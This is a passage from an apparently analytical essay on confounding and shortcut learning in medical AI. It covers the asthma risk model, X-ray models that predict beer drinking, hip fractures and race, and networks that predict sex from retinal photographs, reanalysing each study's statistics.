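Cooper and colleagues acknowledged in 1997 that their approach assumes that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Asthma patients are a likely counterexample. The best data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home, but Cooper and colleagues ruled this out as unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, so that only some could consult the model, and comparing how their patients fared. They also planned to use data from another study, which included people treated at home, to make separate predictions for each place of treatment.

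The 2005 study included people treated at home, but its estimate of the model's benefits still relied on the old assumption. The neural network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, and only five of the 394 (1.3%) had died or become severely ill. However, doctors had treated only 280 of the 686 at home, so at least 114 of the 394 had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that the network recommended home treatment only at very low predicted risk and took many patient characteristics into account. The low threshold does little to protect a group like the asthma patients, because their predicted risk is low as a result of effective treatment.

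### Whether intensive care explains the pattern

Caruana and colleagues present the intensive care explanation as fact, whereas *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* calls it likely. The cautious wording seems right, since the 46 variables include no treatment data that could confirm the explanation.

Later hospital data suggest that admission to intensive care is not the whole explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed 2,469 people with severe sepsis, all of them in intensive care. Within 28 days, 21.6% of the 125 patients with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. One possible reason is that doctors admit asthma patients to intensive care when they are less ill, which would be another effect of caution. These are raw death rates, though, and the groups may have differed in other ways, such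 as age.

The association also appears in studies of Covid-19. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of Spanish studies, found 27% lower odds of death among hospitalised patients with asthma. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality*, another meta-analysis, found more deaths with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease but not with asthma. So the result from the 1980s was probably not peculiar to one database. But either better care or some protective effect of asthma or its drugs could explain a recurring association, and more data on hospital deaths won't distinguish between these explanations without details of treatment.

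### Jumps in risk at round numbers

Other curves in the 2015 model also looked strange, and the one for heart rate did so because of how the data were coded. It did not distinguish between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded value in that range, because the database had coded both normal and missing values as zero. This applied to 91% of patients.

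The age curve had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first. Doctors might have begun to treat patients differently at 86, or the second jump might be an accident of the model, since the error bars were wider there. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents an editing tool and describes a hypothetical case in which doctors use it to replace the second jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87, which fits what they know about ageing. If the jump did come from how hospitals treated very old people, this edit would remove the evidence of that difference in treatment.

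Lengerich and colleagues deliberately look for such jumps. They reason that the danger from a disease usually rises smoothly with a blood value, whereas doctors often start treatment at a round number. A strictly followed threshold can produce a sudden drop in deaths, while a loosely followed one can produce a hump, with the highest risk among patients just short of treatment. For each possible jump, they use a statistical test to compare how well the data fit the learned curve and a version with a straight line across the jump. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* gives a separate reason to doubt sharp medical cut-offs, which is that published ones often mark little more than the middle of the group studied.

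In the pneumonia data, Lengerich and colleagues found that risk rose sharply when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 and was lower at creatinine levels above 5 mg/dL, although such levels indicate advanced kidney failure. They then examined three sets of intensive care records from a single hospital, spanning about three decades. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 had faded in the newer records, but one at 80 remained. In all three sets, the risk of death fell once blood sodium passed 150 mEq/L, and it was lower above 155 than at 145, the upper end of the healthy range.

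The newest records also include treatments, so this explanation could be checked more directly than the one for asthma. Doctors gave more water and electrolytes at the sodium levels where the risk fell. Treatment and risk match less closely for creatinine. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, which takes over the work of the kidneys, rose sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and again at 6 mg/dL. The increase at 6 fits the lower risk at very high levels, but patients between 3 and 5 had the highest risk, even though many more of them received the therapy than patients below 3.

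Lengerich and colleagues suggest that extending such treatments to patients with less extreme values might save lives. The curves cannot show whether it would, because a treatment that helps the sickest patients may help others less or harm them. The treatment records support the idea that medical practice shaped the curves, but Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies could establish that the thresholds cause deaths.

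## X-rays that predict race, beer drinking and hip fractures

The pneumonia data consisted of 46 named variables, so anyone could see that asthma was one of them. An X-ray has no such list, and besides bones and organs it carries traces of the scanner, its settings and the hospital. A neural network can pick these up without anyone noticing. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling demonstrated this in 2024 by getting a neural network to tell from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoids beer or refried beans, which should have been impossible.

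The researchers used ResNet18, a common and fairly small image network, and more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study whose participants also answered questions about their diet. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that the networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for refried beans and 0.73 for beer. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes the researchers as ruling out both "a hidden truth about beans or beer" in the knee and "mere chance".

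The predictions came from the patients' race and sex, the city of the clinic and the model of the scanner, as Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* reports. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet18 on the same collection of X-rays to identify the clinic where each one was taken, and it was right more than 95% of the time. They also found that patients differed considerably from clinic to clinic.

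A difference in diet between clinics could alone produce such AUCs. As an invented example, suppose two clinics each X-ray 1,000 people, and 600 avoid beans at the first clinic but only 300 at the second. A network that detects only the clinic gives everyone at the first clinic the same higher score. In random pairs of one avoider and one non-avoider, the avoider scores higher 42% of the time and the two tie 45% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.65.

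When Hill and his co-authors removed differences in manufacturer and site, the networks found other patterns. Dartmouth Health, their employer, describes these attempts as "only marginally successful" in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Hill adds that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had previously ignored. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

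### An absurd label as a null control

Knees contain no direct trace of beans, so the bean label works as a null control. Its AUC measures how well a model can predict a label from indirect links in the data alone. Suppose a model used the same X-rays to predict which patients will later have severe pain, and reached an AUC of 0.70. As a discovery about knees, that result is less impressive next to the 0.73 for beer than next to guessing.

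The comparison is only rough, because beer drinking may be more closely tied to sex and city than pain is. In that case, beer gives a baseline that is too high, and another absurd label might give one that is too low. Using several such labels would at least give a range.

Knee anatomy can also help to predict beer drinking, because men on average drink more beer than women and have larger knee bones. This correlation is consistent with prior knowledge, which rules out only a direct effect of beer on the X-ray. The anatomical part of the signal is a misread association, while the part that comes from the scanner is a shortcut.

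A heatmap would not have revealed the problem, because the networks also produced heatmaps for their predictions about refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls these heatmaps spurious.

People are less likely to look for such cues when the label is plausible. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that a network for detecting pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from (recounted in the review *AI pitfalls and what not to do*). Pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, so recognising the hospital helped on the original data, but the network performed inconsistently at new hospitals. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee (2021) audited models that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays and concluded that these also selected "shortcuts over signal". A Physics World headline called models of this kind unsuitable for clinical use. *Training certified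 detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* also attributes such models' poor results elsewhere to shortcuts hidden in the training data.

### Matching patients with and without hip fractures

In a real diagnosis, some of the signal should come from the anatomy, but it is difficult to separate from everything else. One way is to compare patients who match on everything recorded except the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using 23,602 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, about 3% of which came from patients with a fracture.

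A model detected hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. Similar models could predict from the X-ray which scanner model was used (AUC 1.00) and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). Both help predict fractures because doctors send patients to different departments depending on what they suspect. A model given only such hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve it.

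To find out what the image model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed which patients they tested it on. The test set contained 5,970 X-rays, 207 of them with a fracture. After choosing the variables to match on, they calculated how much each patient with a fracture differed from each patient without one. They used Gower's method, which scores the difference in each variable from 0 to 1 and averages the scores. For age, the score is the difference divided by the range of ages in the data. For a category such as the scanner model, it is 0 if the two patients match and 1 if they don't.

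For example, an 80-year-old woman with a fracture has recently fallen and was X-rayed on scanner A. If ages in the data span 100 years, a 70-year-old woman without a fracture who has also fallen and was X-rayed on scanner A differs from her by (0.1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.025. An 80-year-old woman who has not fallen and was X-rayed on scanner B differs from her by (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The 70-year-old is therefore the better match.

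Badgeley and colleagues matched each X-ray with a fracture to the most similar X-ray without one, based on variables such as falls and scanner, and used no X-ray twice. In the matched set, falls and scanner A are about as common with a fracture as without, so neither helps to predict a fracture, but a visible break in the bone still would. The team repeated the matching with longer lists of variables.

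| How Badgeley and colleagues chose the patients without a fracture | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body-mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on these and on hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from guessing (its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58). Few studies had matched patients at all, and those that did had usually matched only on age and sex, which would have missed the problem. Matching on symptoms also evened out the odds of a fracture between the two main scanners, so the patients' symptoms may not be the only reason for the fall to 0.67.

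Matching does not necessarily make the test harder for a model that really detects fractures. Badgeley and colleagues checked this with a model that William Gale and colleagues had trained on X-rays from Australian emergency patients. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls, although this test was less strict because the Australian data had fewer variables to match on.

The two models differed in ways that may explain the result. Gale's model first located the hip joint and then examined it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and it was trained on about twice as many examples, 12% of them fractures. The New York model shrank the whole X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and then reduced it to ten numbers. The model of scanner used was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. A fine crack in the bone could easily have been lost before the New York model could learn to detect it. Badgeley and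 colleagues deliberately simplified their model to compare many versions, so their result is good evidence about what this model did, but not that fracture detectors in general ignore fractures.

Badgeley and colleagues also explain how a model's use of true facts about the patient, such as age, can cause problems. Using these facts helps a model that works alone. But a doctor who already knows that a patient is old and has fallen may treat the model's score as separate evidence, and so count the same facts twice. The researchers simulated this by combining the image score with the patient data as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

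### Race in medical images

Everyone agrees that a correct hip fracture detector should look for a break in the bone, but nobody knows what networks are picking up when they predict race from an X-ray. Radiologists had generally assumed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, and treated race as a social category rather than a biological one.

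Networks predicted race from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on three large collections, and 0.91 to 0.98 on collections they had not been trained on. They could also predict race from chest CT scans (0.96), X-rays of the neck and the hand (about 0.9 for both) and mammograms (0.81).

Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations by trying to predict race from a suspected feature alone and by checking whether the image networks still worked among patients who were alike in that feature. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, while the image networks reached 0.92 to 0.99 within groups of similar body-mass index. Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 together with age, compared with 0.81 for the mammograms. Diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. *Reading Race* (2021), the study's preprint, found that body-mass index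 and breast density do differ by race, but these differences are evidently too small to account for the networks' success.

A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75, which fits this account less well. Balancing data usually means discarding much of it, so the smaller training set may be responsible. The article lists the figure in a table but doesn't discuss it.

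Gichoya and colleagues removed parts of the images to find where the information about race was. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse patterns in an image, such as the overall shape of the chest, and blurs the rest. The AUC dropped substantially only when the images were very blurred. A high-pass filter keeps edges and fine texture. When this filter was set high, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well. Networks did better than chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels, though the AUC was above 0.95 only at 160 × 160 or more.

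Masking gave similar results. Models could predict race to some extent from the lungs alone, better from the image without the lungs, and best from the whole image. Covering the regions that a heatmap marked as important reduced the AUC, but it remained at 0.67 or higher. When the image was divided into a grid of nine squares, models could usually predict race almost as well from a single square as from the whole image.

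Gichoya and colleagues conclude that the information is spread throughout the image and will be very hard to remove. This is well supported, but it does little to identify where the information comes from. A difference in bone or soft tissue could affect many parts of an X-ray, and so could a difference in exposure or in the scanner's image processing.

### Grey levels and the position of the patient

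In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues reduced each of 298,827 X-rays to the percentage of its pixels at each level of grey from 1 to 255. This removed all shapes from the image, although a larger body still changes the proportions of light and dark. From these percentages alone, their best model separated Black patients from all others with an AUC of 0.77.

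The best model's reported AUC of 0.77 may be too high. The table lists its accuracy as 68.5%, but three other models that used the same pooled data for this or a similar task had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.70 and accuracies of 75% to 77%, so the best model's two numbers may be swapped. Pooling may also have raised the AUC. The hospitals had different shares of Black patients and their images may have had different grey levels, so a model could score higher by recognising the hospital. On the largest single collection, the AUC was only about 0.60.

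Burns and colleagues also trained a network on full images from one scanner model, all taken at the same tube voltage, and it still predicted race with an AUC of 0.99. A network can therefore predict race without differences in scanner model or tube voltage, although it may use them where they exist. They also limited the exposure, but it could still vary fourfold, so differences in exposure may have helped the network.

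These controls did not include the patient's position. Technicians usually send the beam from back to front through a patient who can stand, and from front to back through one who has to stay in bed. If patients of one race are more often X-rayed in bed, the direction of the beam, known as the view, will help to predict race. Lotter studied this in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). According to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), Lotter found that technical parameters such as the view contribute strongly to the prediction of race. This casts doubt on Gichoya and colleagues' assumption that the patients in two of their collections were imaged by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

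*RadDiff* (2026) goes further and concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive the prediction. Its researchers trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays, selected images of White and Asian patients that the network classified with more than 95% confidence, and used a program to describe in words how the two sets differed. Such a comparison can suggest what to test next, but it doesn't show that the network relied on those differences, let alone that they account for most of the signal. To show that, someone would have to remove the differences and measure how far the AUC falls.

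None of these studies states what share of the signal is explained, and their AUCs can't simply be converted into one. For the Emory University X-rays, age, sex, disease and body build together gave an AUC of 0.65, and an image network gave 0.97. Measured as the distance above guessing, the share is

(0.65 − 0.5) / (0.97 − 0.5) = 32%

Another measure is the distance d between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For independent cues the values of d² add up, which makes d² the more natural quantity to divide into shares. An AUC of 0.65 corresponds to d = 0.54 and an AUC of 0.97 to d = 2.66, so the share is now

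0.54² / 2.66² = 4%

The two answers differ by a factor of eight, and neither includes the view or the scanner. On present evidence, much of the signal in chest X-rays remains unexplained. Acquisition accounts for some of it, but the 0.99 on a single scanner model suggests that something else contributes too, which could be anatomy, another difference in how staff take the images, or both.

### Whether diagnostic models use race

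A network that can learn to predict race does not necessarily use race when trained to find disease. Gichoya and colleagues did not test this, but they say that models "appear to make use of this capability", citing earlier reports that diagnostic models miss disease more often in Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen are more doubtful, citing work by Ben Glocker and colleagues in which these disparities tended to disappear once the analysis accounted for age, sex and the distribution of diseases. Glocker's group also found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on everyday photographs, a task that did not require learning about race.

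To measure this information directly, Sutariya and Petersen trained networks to diagnose disease, then replaced the last layer with one trained to predict race, keeping the other layers frozen. On X-rays from another hospital, the AUC for race was 0.62, far below that of networks trained to predict race. Blacking out everything but the lungs and a margin around them lowered it to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70. Cropping the image to a rectangle around the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.59 and left the AUC for diagnosis almost unchanged.

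They recommend cropping, but its benefit depends on which hospital the test patients come from. On new patients from the training hospital, neither method much affected how well race could be predicted. Removing racial information also didn't reliably make diagnosis more equal. At the outside hospital, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups was 0.078 for untreated images, 0.079 with blacking out and 0.068 with cropping. Blacking out removed the most racial information, so it should have reduced the gap most if race were the main reason for the unequal results.

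### Hiding the anatomy

Masking can also test whether a diagnostic model needs the part of the body where the disease is. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays labelled for five conditions, including pneumonia and effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained separate networks on whole images, on the lungs alone and on images without the lungs. They cut some versions along the outline of the lungs and others along a rectangle, because an outline reveals the shape of what has been removed.

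Even with the whole rectangle missing, networks detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74 and effusion with an AUC of at least 0.85. Year of birth, sex and X-ray view together gave AUCs of only 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion, so the networks were also using other information. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole images did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone. On precisely cut-out lungs, some of these networks did no better than chance.

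Part of this could be legitimate. An enlarged heart, one of the five conditions, remains visible when only the lungs are missing, and effusion can extend beyond the outline. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to look at a sample of the images. The images without the relevant region included 35 cases of the five conditions. The resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The resident also had difficulty with many complete images, partly because information about the view was missing, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the networks' advantage.

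SHAP maps suggested that pacemakers raised the score for an enlarged heart, a cue that makes medical sense. In images without the relevant region, SHAP marked areas at the edge of the picture for no reason the researchers could identify.

The networks trained on images without lungs did poorly on X-rays from another collection, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.63, as expected if they relied on shortcuts specific to their training data. But networks trained on the lungs alone did little better, and those trained on whole images reached only 0.56 to 0.72. The test images were also unmasked, which put the networks trained on masked images at a disadvantage, so their low scores are weaker evidence of shortcuts than they seem.

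The same procedure gave a reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors recognise partly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. With 1,345 photographs of the retina, networks had an AUC of 0.68 on whole images and 0.78 on the disc alone. Without the disc they were close to guessing, at 0.58 or 0.44 depending on the shape of the mask. A model that uses the right part of the image should show this pattern.

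Doctors, however, judge glaucoma by the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the disc. Disc size alone is not a sign of the disease. Sourget and colleagues tested whether disc size affected the networks by enlarging the visible area around the disc in only one class of pictures. For the network trained on discs, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement and stayed there at larger ones, so the network could separate the classes perfectly by a feature unrelated to glaucoma. Doctors may make a similar mistake, since they are more likely to misjudge large discs as diseased and small ones as healthy.

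The test is limited because an enlarged mask also reveals a ring of retina that this network had never seen in training, and the network may have responded to the ring as well as to the size. Either way, the problem did not show up in the earlier AUCs. Masking the disc could show that the network needed that region, but not which property of the region it used, and a heatmap that marked the disc would have had the same weakness. Disc size varies between populations, so a network that relies on it could be less accurate for groups that are rare in the training data.

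## Patient sex in photographs of the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. These fundus photographs show the optic disc, the blood vessels that spread out from it, and the macula, the central area, which has a small pit called the fovea in the middle. Doctors did not expect the photographs to show whether the patient was a man or a woman. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes such a prediction as "previously inconceivable to those who spent their careers looking at retinas".

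This belief was about what people can see. Three-dimensional scans had already shown differences in retinal thickness between the sexes, so nobody had good reason to think that men's and women's eyes were identical. If a network predicts sex well in new patients, the photographs must contain information about it. Researchers have to measure eyes to learn whether a particular feature, such as the number of vessels, differs between men and women, and they have to experiment on the network to learn whether it relies on that feature.

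### How well networks predict sex

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict sex, age, blood pressure and other traits. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 both on 12,026 new patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and on 999 new patients from EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. The training photographs came from the same two sources, so the networks could still have been using something peculiar to those sources.

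Korot and colleagues, who are doctors, trained a network to predict sex from UK Biobank photographs, using software that requires no programming. Its accuracy was 86.5% on new UK Biobank photographs (an AUC of 0.93) and 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital. Nearly all of the drop came from eyes with disease at the fovea. Accuracy was 69.4% on the 108 Moorfields photographs of such eyes and 85.4% on the other 144.

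Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea is important for the prediction. But an eye with disease at the fovea may be abnormal elsewhere too, and a network trained mostly on healthy eyes might do badly on any diseased eye. The network reached 77% on 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess. Much of the signal therefore doesn't depend on fine detail.

Ophthalmologists proposed many explanations, and Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) list some of them in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. They tested a genetic one. In most women, each cell uses only one of its two X chromosomes, which might produce a mosaic pattern in the light-sensitive cells. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and therefore no mosaic, yet the researchers' network classified 33 of 36 of them as female. The network can evidently classify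 people as female without the mosaic, but this test doesn't rule out the other explanations.

*Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports networks that predicted sex in a mixed group of patients, with an AUC of 0.80 from fundus photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina. Make-up is a less likely explanation for these results. Sex also has a less obvious influence than race on which clinic or machine a patient gets. The claim that the retina carries information about sex is therefore well supported.

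### Turning explanations into hypotheses

Identifying the information is much harder. Poplin and colleagues made heatmaps with smaller, less accurate networks that they had trained separately, not with the networks that scored 0.97. Ophthalmologists who did not know what the maps were meant to explain found the optic disc highlighted in 78% of the maps for sex and the vessels in 71%. But as in the glaucoma experiment, the highlighting doesn't show which property of the disc matters.

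In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used explanations only as a source of ideas, which they then tested by measuring eyes. They first trained and tested an image network on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes from a public collection and Vancouver General Hospital. Its AUC was 0.66 on the public photographs and 0.73 on the Vancouver ones. As a null control, they trained the same network on shuffled labels, which gave AUCs of 0.48 and 0.42.

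They then made heatmaps, and they altered photographs step by step to raise the network's output for "male" or "female". In the "male" versions, thick tubes resembling vessels appeared and the optic disc became sharper. The researchers used these pictures to draw up 14 hypotheses, each naming a measurement and the sex in which it should be larger.

Next they measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, half of them from men, and kept nine. They measured these nine again in another 400 photographs, and five differed significantly between men and women in the expected direction. The table gives the size of each difference in standard deviations and the p-value from the second set, corrected for the number of tests.

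| Hypothesis | Difference in 100 photographs | Difference in 400 photographs | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| More nodes in men's vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Darker ring around men's optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| More vessel cover in men, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
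| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
| More vessel cover in men, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.404 |
| Larger vessel-free zone at women's fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.416 |
| More vessel cover in men, whole photograph | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |

The second set of photographs was essential because, even if none of the 14 features differed between the sexes and the tests were independent, there would be a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one passing at the 5% level. Differences that pass a first screening also tend to be overestimated, because some passed partly by chance. The difference in branches fell from 1.07 to 0.27, a larger drop than chance would normally produce, so the two sets may also have differed in some other way.

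Delavari and colleagues had not used the second set to choose their hypotheses, so they had to correct for only nine tests. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is designed to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted results below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. If a larger p-value has a smaller corrected value, the method uses that value for both. Vessel cover in the upper outer quarter had an uncorrected p-value of about 0.027 and ranked fifth, so its corrected value is about 0.027 × 9/5, or 0.048.

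### How secure the five differences are

The weaker results depend on several choices. Ten features had p-values below 0.05 in the screening, although the article counts nine. Vessel cover in the macula passed but is missing from the second table, while vessel cover in the whole photograph is in that table but not in the article's list of features that passed. If the researchers had retested all ten and vessel cover in the macula had failed, the corrected p-values of the two weakest features would have been 0.050 and 0.054.

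The p-values also match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers stated the directions in advance. With two-sided tests, the p-values would double, and only the nodes, the branches and the dark ring would stay below 0.05.

The 400 photographs also came from only 297 people, according to the preprint, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*. The tests treated every photograph as independent, but a person's two eyes are usually alike. If each measurement correlates at 0.8 between the two eyes and nobody contributed more than two photographs, the standard errors grow by about 19%, and all five corrected p-values rise to between 0.05 and 0.10.

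Nodes, branches and total length all measure the same vessel network, so they hardly count as separate discoveries. When the preprint excludes eyes with mild abnormalities around the disc, the difference in the dark ring shrinks only from 0.24 to 0.20, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.053 in the smaller sample. These differences are plausible but need to be replicated at another hospital, using one eye per person.

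The procedure is sound, and it works wherever the hypotheses come from. If an artefact in an explanation had suggested a difference that doesn't exist, the measurements would probably have exposed it. But because the procedure doesn't depend on the source of a hypothesis, a verified difference doesn't prove that the explanation was faithful to the network. The study also doesn't show that the explanations were better than other sources of ideas, since it had no comparison list of hypotheses from ophthalmologists who hadn't seen the explanations.

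### Teaching ophthalmologists to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues also showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each with one from a man and one from a woman, and asked them to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than guessing and confirms the old belief that specialists can't tell a patient's sex from these photographs. After about 15 minutes of training, with a presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they scored 65.9%. A group of 31 people with no experience of fundus photographs improved about as much, from 52.0% to 66.2%.

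Delavari and colleagues compare this to an experiment on telling the sex of day-old chicks, in which beginners matched professionals once they were told what to look for. In both cases, the main difficulty may be discovering the cue.

The training shows that people can learn to see some difference between the photographs, but it is weaker evidence about which difference they see. Participants could have learned other, undescribed cues from the feedback. A group that received the feedback without the presentation would have helped separate the effects of the two.

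The score for pairs is directly comparable to an AUC, which also compares random pairs, so the trained ophthalmologists did about as well as the network on the public collection. Dieck and colleagues had less success with an online quiz that taught about 200 people to judge the angle between two veins. Participants averaged 54%, but they judged single photographs, which is harder than comparing two. If the impressions of maleness follow normal distributions, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, so the difference in format explains part of the gap.

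Ipek Oruc, who led the Vancouver research, takes the gap between the human score of 66% and 100% as a sign that more differences are still undiscovered, according to the Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*. The human score alone can't establish this, because men's and women's eyes might overlap in appearance. The AUC of 0.97 is a better reason to expect more differences.

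### From small differences to an AUC of 0.97

The verified features differ by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier for race, a single feature with a difference of d = 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.56, and one with d = 0.3 gives 0.58. An AUC of 0.97 requires d = 2.66, and because d² adds up, the number of independent features needed is

2.66² / 0.3² ≈ 79, or 2.66² / 0.2² ≈ 177

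Small differences could therefore produce an AUC of 0.97, but only if there were roughly 80 to 180 of them and each added new information. If the five verified features were independent, their d² would add up to 0.30, which gives an AUC of 0.65. Counting the three measurements of the vessel network as one lowers the AUC to 0.62. That AUC is not far below the Vancouver network's results, but a d² of 0.30 is only 4% of the 7.1 needed for an AUC of 0.97.

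The calculation may underestimate how well the features predict sex. Measurement error makes the differences look smaller, and a large network might measure the vessels more precisely. Correlated features can also be more informative together than separately, as with the suppressor variables described earlier. But these corrections would have to be enormous to close the gap.

Measuring more features does help. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) used 42 measurements of 1,653 healthy eyes among residents of Kumejima, Japan. The measurements included colours around the disc and at the fovea, the shape of the disc and the angles of the main vessels. Women's discs were more oval than men's, their vessels were closer to the fovea and the area around the disc was greener. Together the measurements predicted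 sex with a score of 80.4%, compared with 77.9% in an earlier study of people in their twenties.

The article calls these scores accuracies, but they are probably AUCs. On a scale from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), the men averaged 0.35 and the women 0.64, both with a standard deviation of 0.23. If both distributions are normal, these figures give an AUC of 0.81 but an accuracy of only 74%. An AUC of 0.80 means d = 1.21, which makes d² about a fifth of its value at an AUC of 0.97. The article also mistakes Poplin and colleagues' AUC of 0.97 for an accuracy of 97%. Its conclusion that the network's cues "remain elusive" is still fair.

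Delavari and colleagues object that the earlier study tested about 40 measurements without correcting for multiple comparisons. That is a good reason to doubt individual features, but it matters less for the combined prediction in the Kumejima data, because the researchers predicted each person's sex from a model fitted to the others.

Multiple comparisons affect the article's main result. Women with high blood pressure had more feminine retinas than other women (p = 0.005), as did women with diabetes (p = 0.017), but only 27 women had diabetes. When the researchers analysed sex, age, smoking and both diseases together, only sex was significantly related to the index.

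These measurements may partly reflect the size of the eye. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* reports that in the Kumejima data, people with more masculine retinas tended to have longer eyes, among both men and women. The differences also seem to develop with age. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) followed 109 schoolchildren in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, and the score for predicting sex rose from 56% at eight and a half years to 73% at eleven and a half.

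### Conflicting results on blood vessels

Four of the five features verified in Vancouver concern vessels, and later studies don't clearly support them. *The German National Cohort*, a 2026 description of a large health study, reports slightly higher vessel density in women across about 28,600 fundus photographs, the opposite of what the Vancouver features suggest. For *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026), Ito, Endo and colleagues scanned 297 healthy eyes and found thinner retinas in women but no sex difference in the density of small vessels in the macula. They cite one earlier study that found higher density in women over 60, another that found higher density in men, and others that found no difference.

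These studies did not all measure the same thing. Ito and colleagues measured fine vessels near the centre of the retina, which ordinary photographs show poorly. The German study measured something closer to the area covered by vessels across the whole photograph, and Delavari and colleagues found no sex difference in that either. Men could have more branches without having a larger area of vessels. But a camera with a fixed angle of view takes in more of the retina in a longer eye, so men's higher branch count might partly reflect their longer eyes. The counts would then differ by sex even if the vessels branched equally densely, and the finding would be a misread association.

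### Whether the network uses these features

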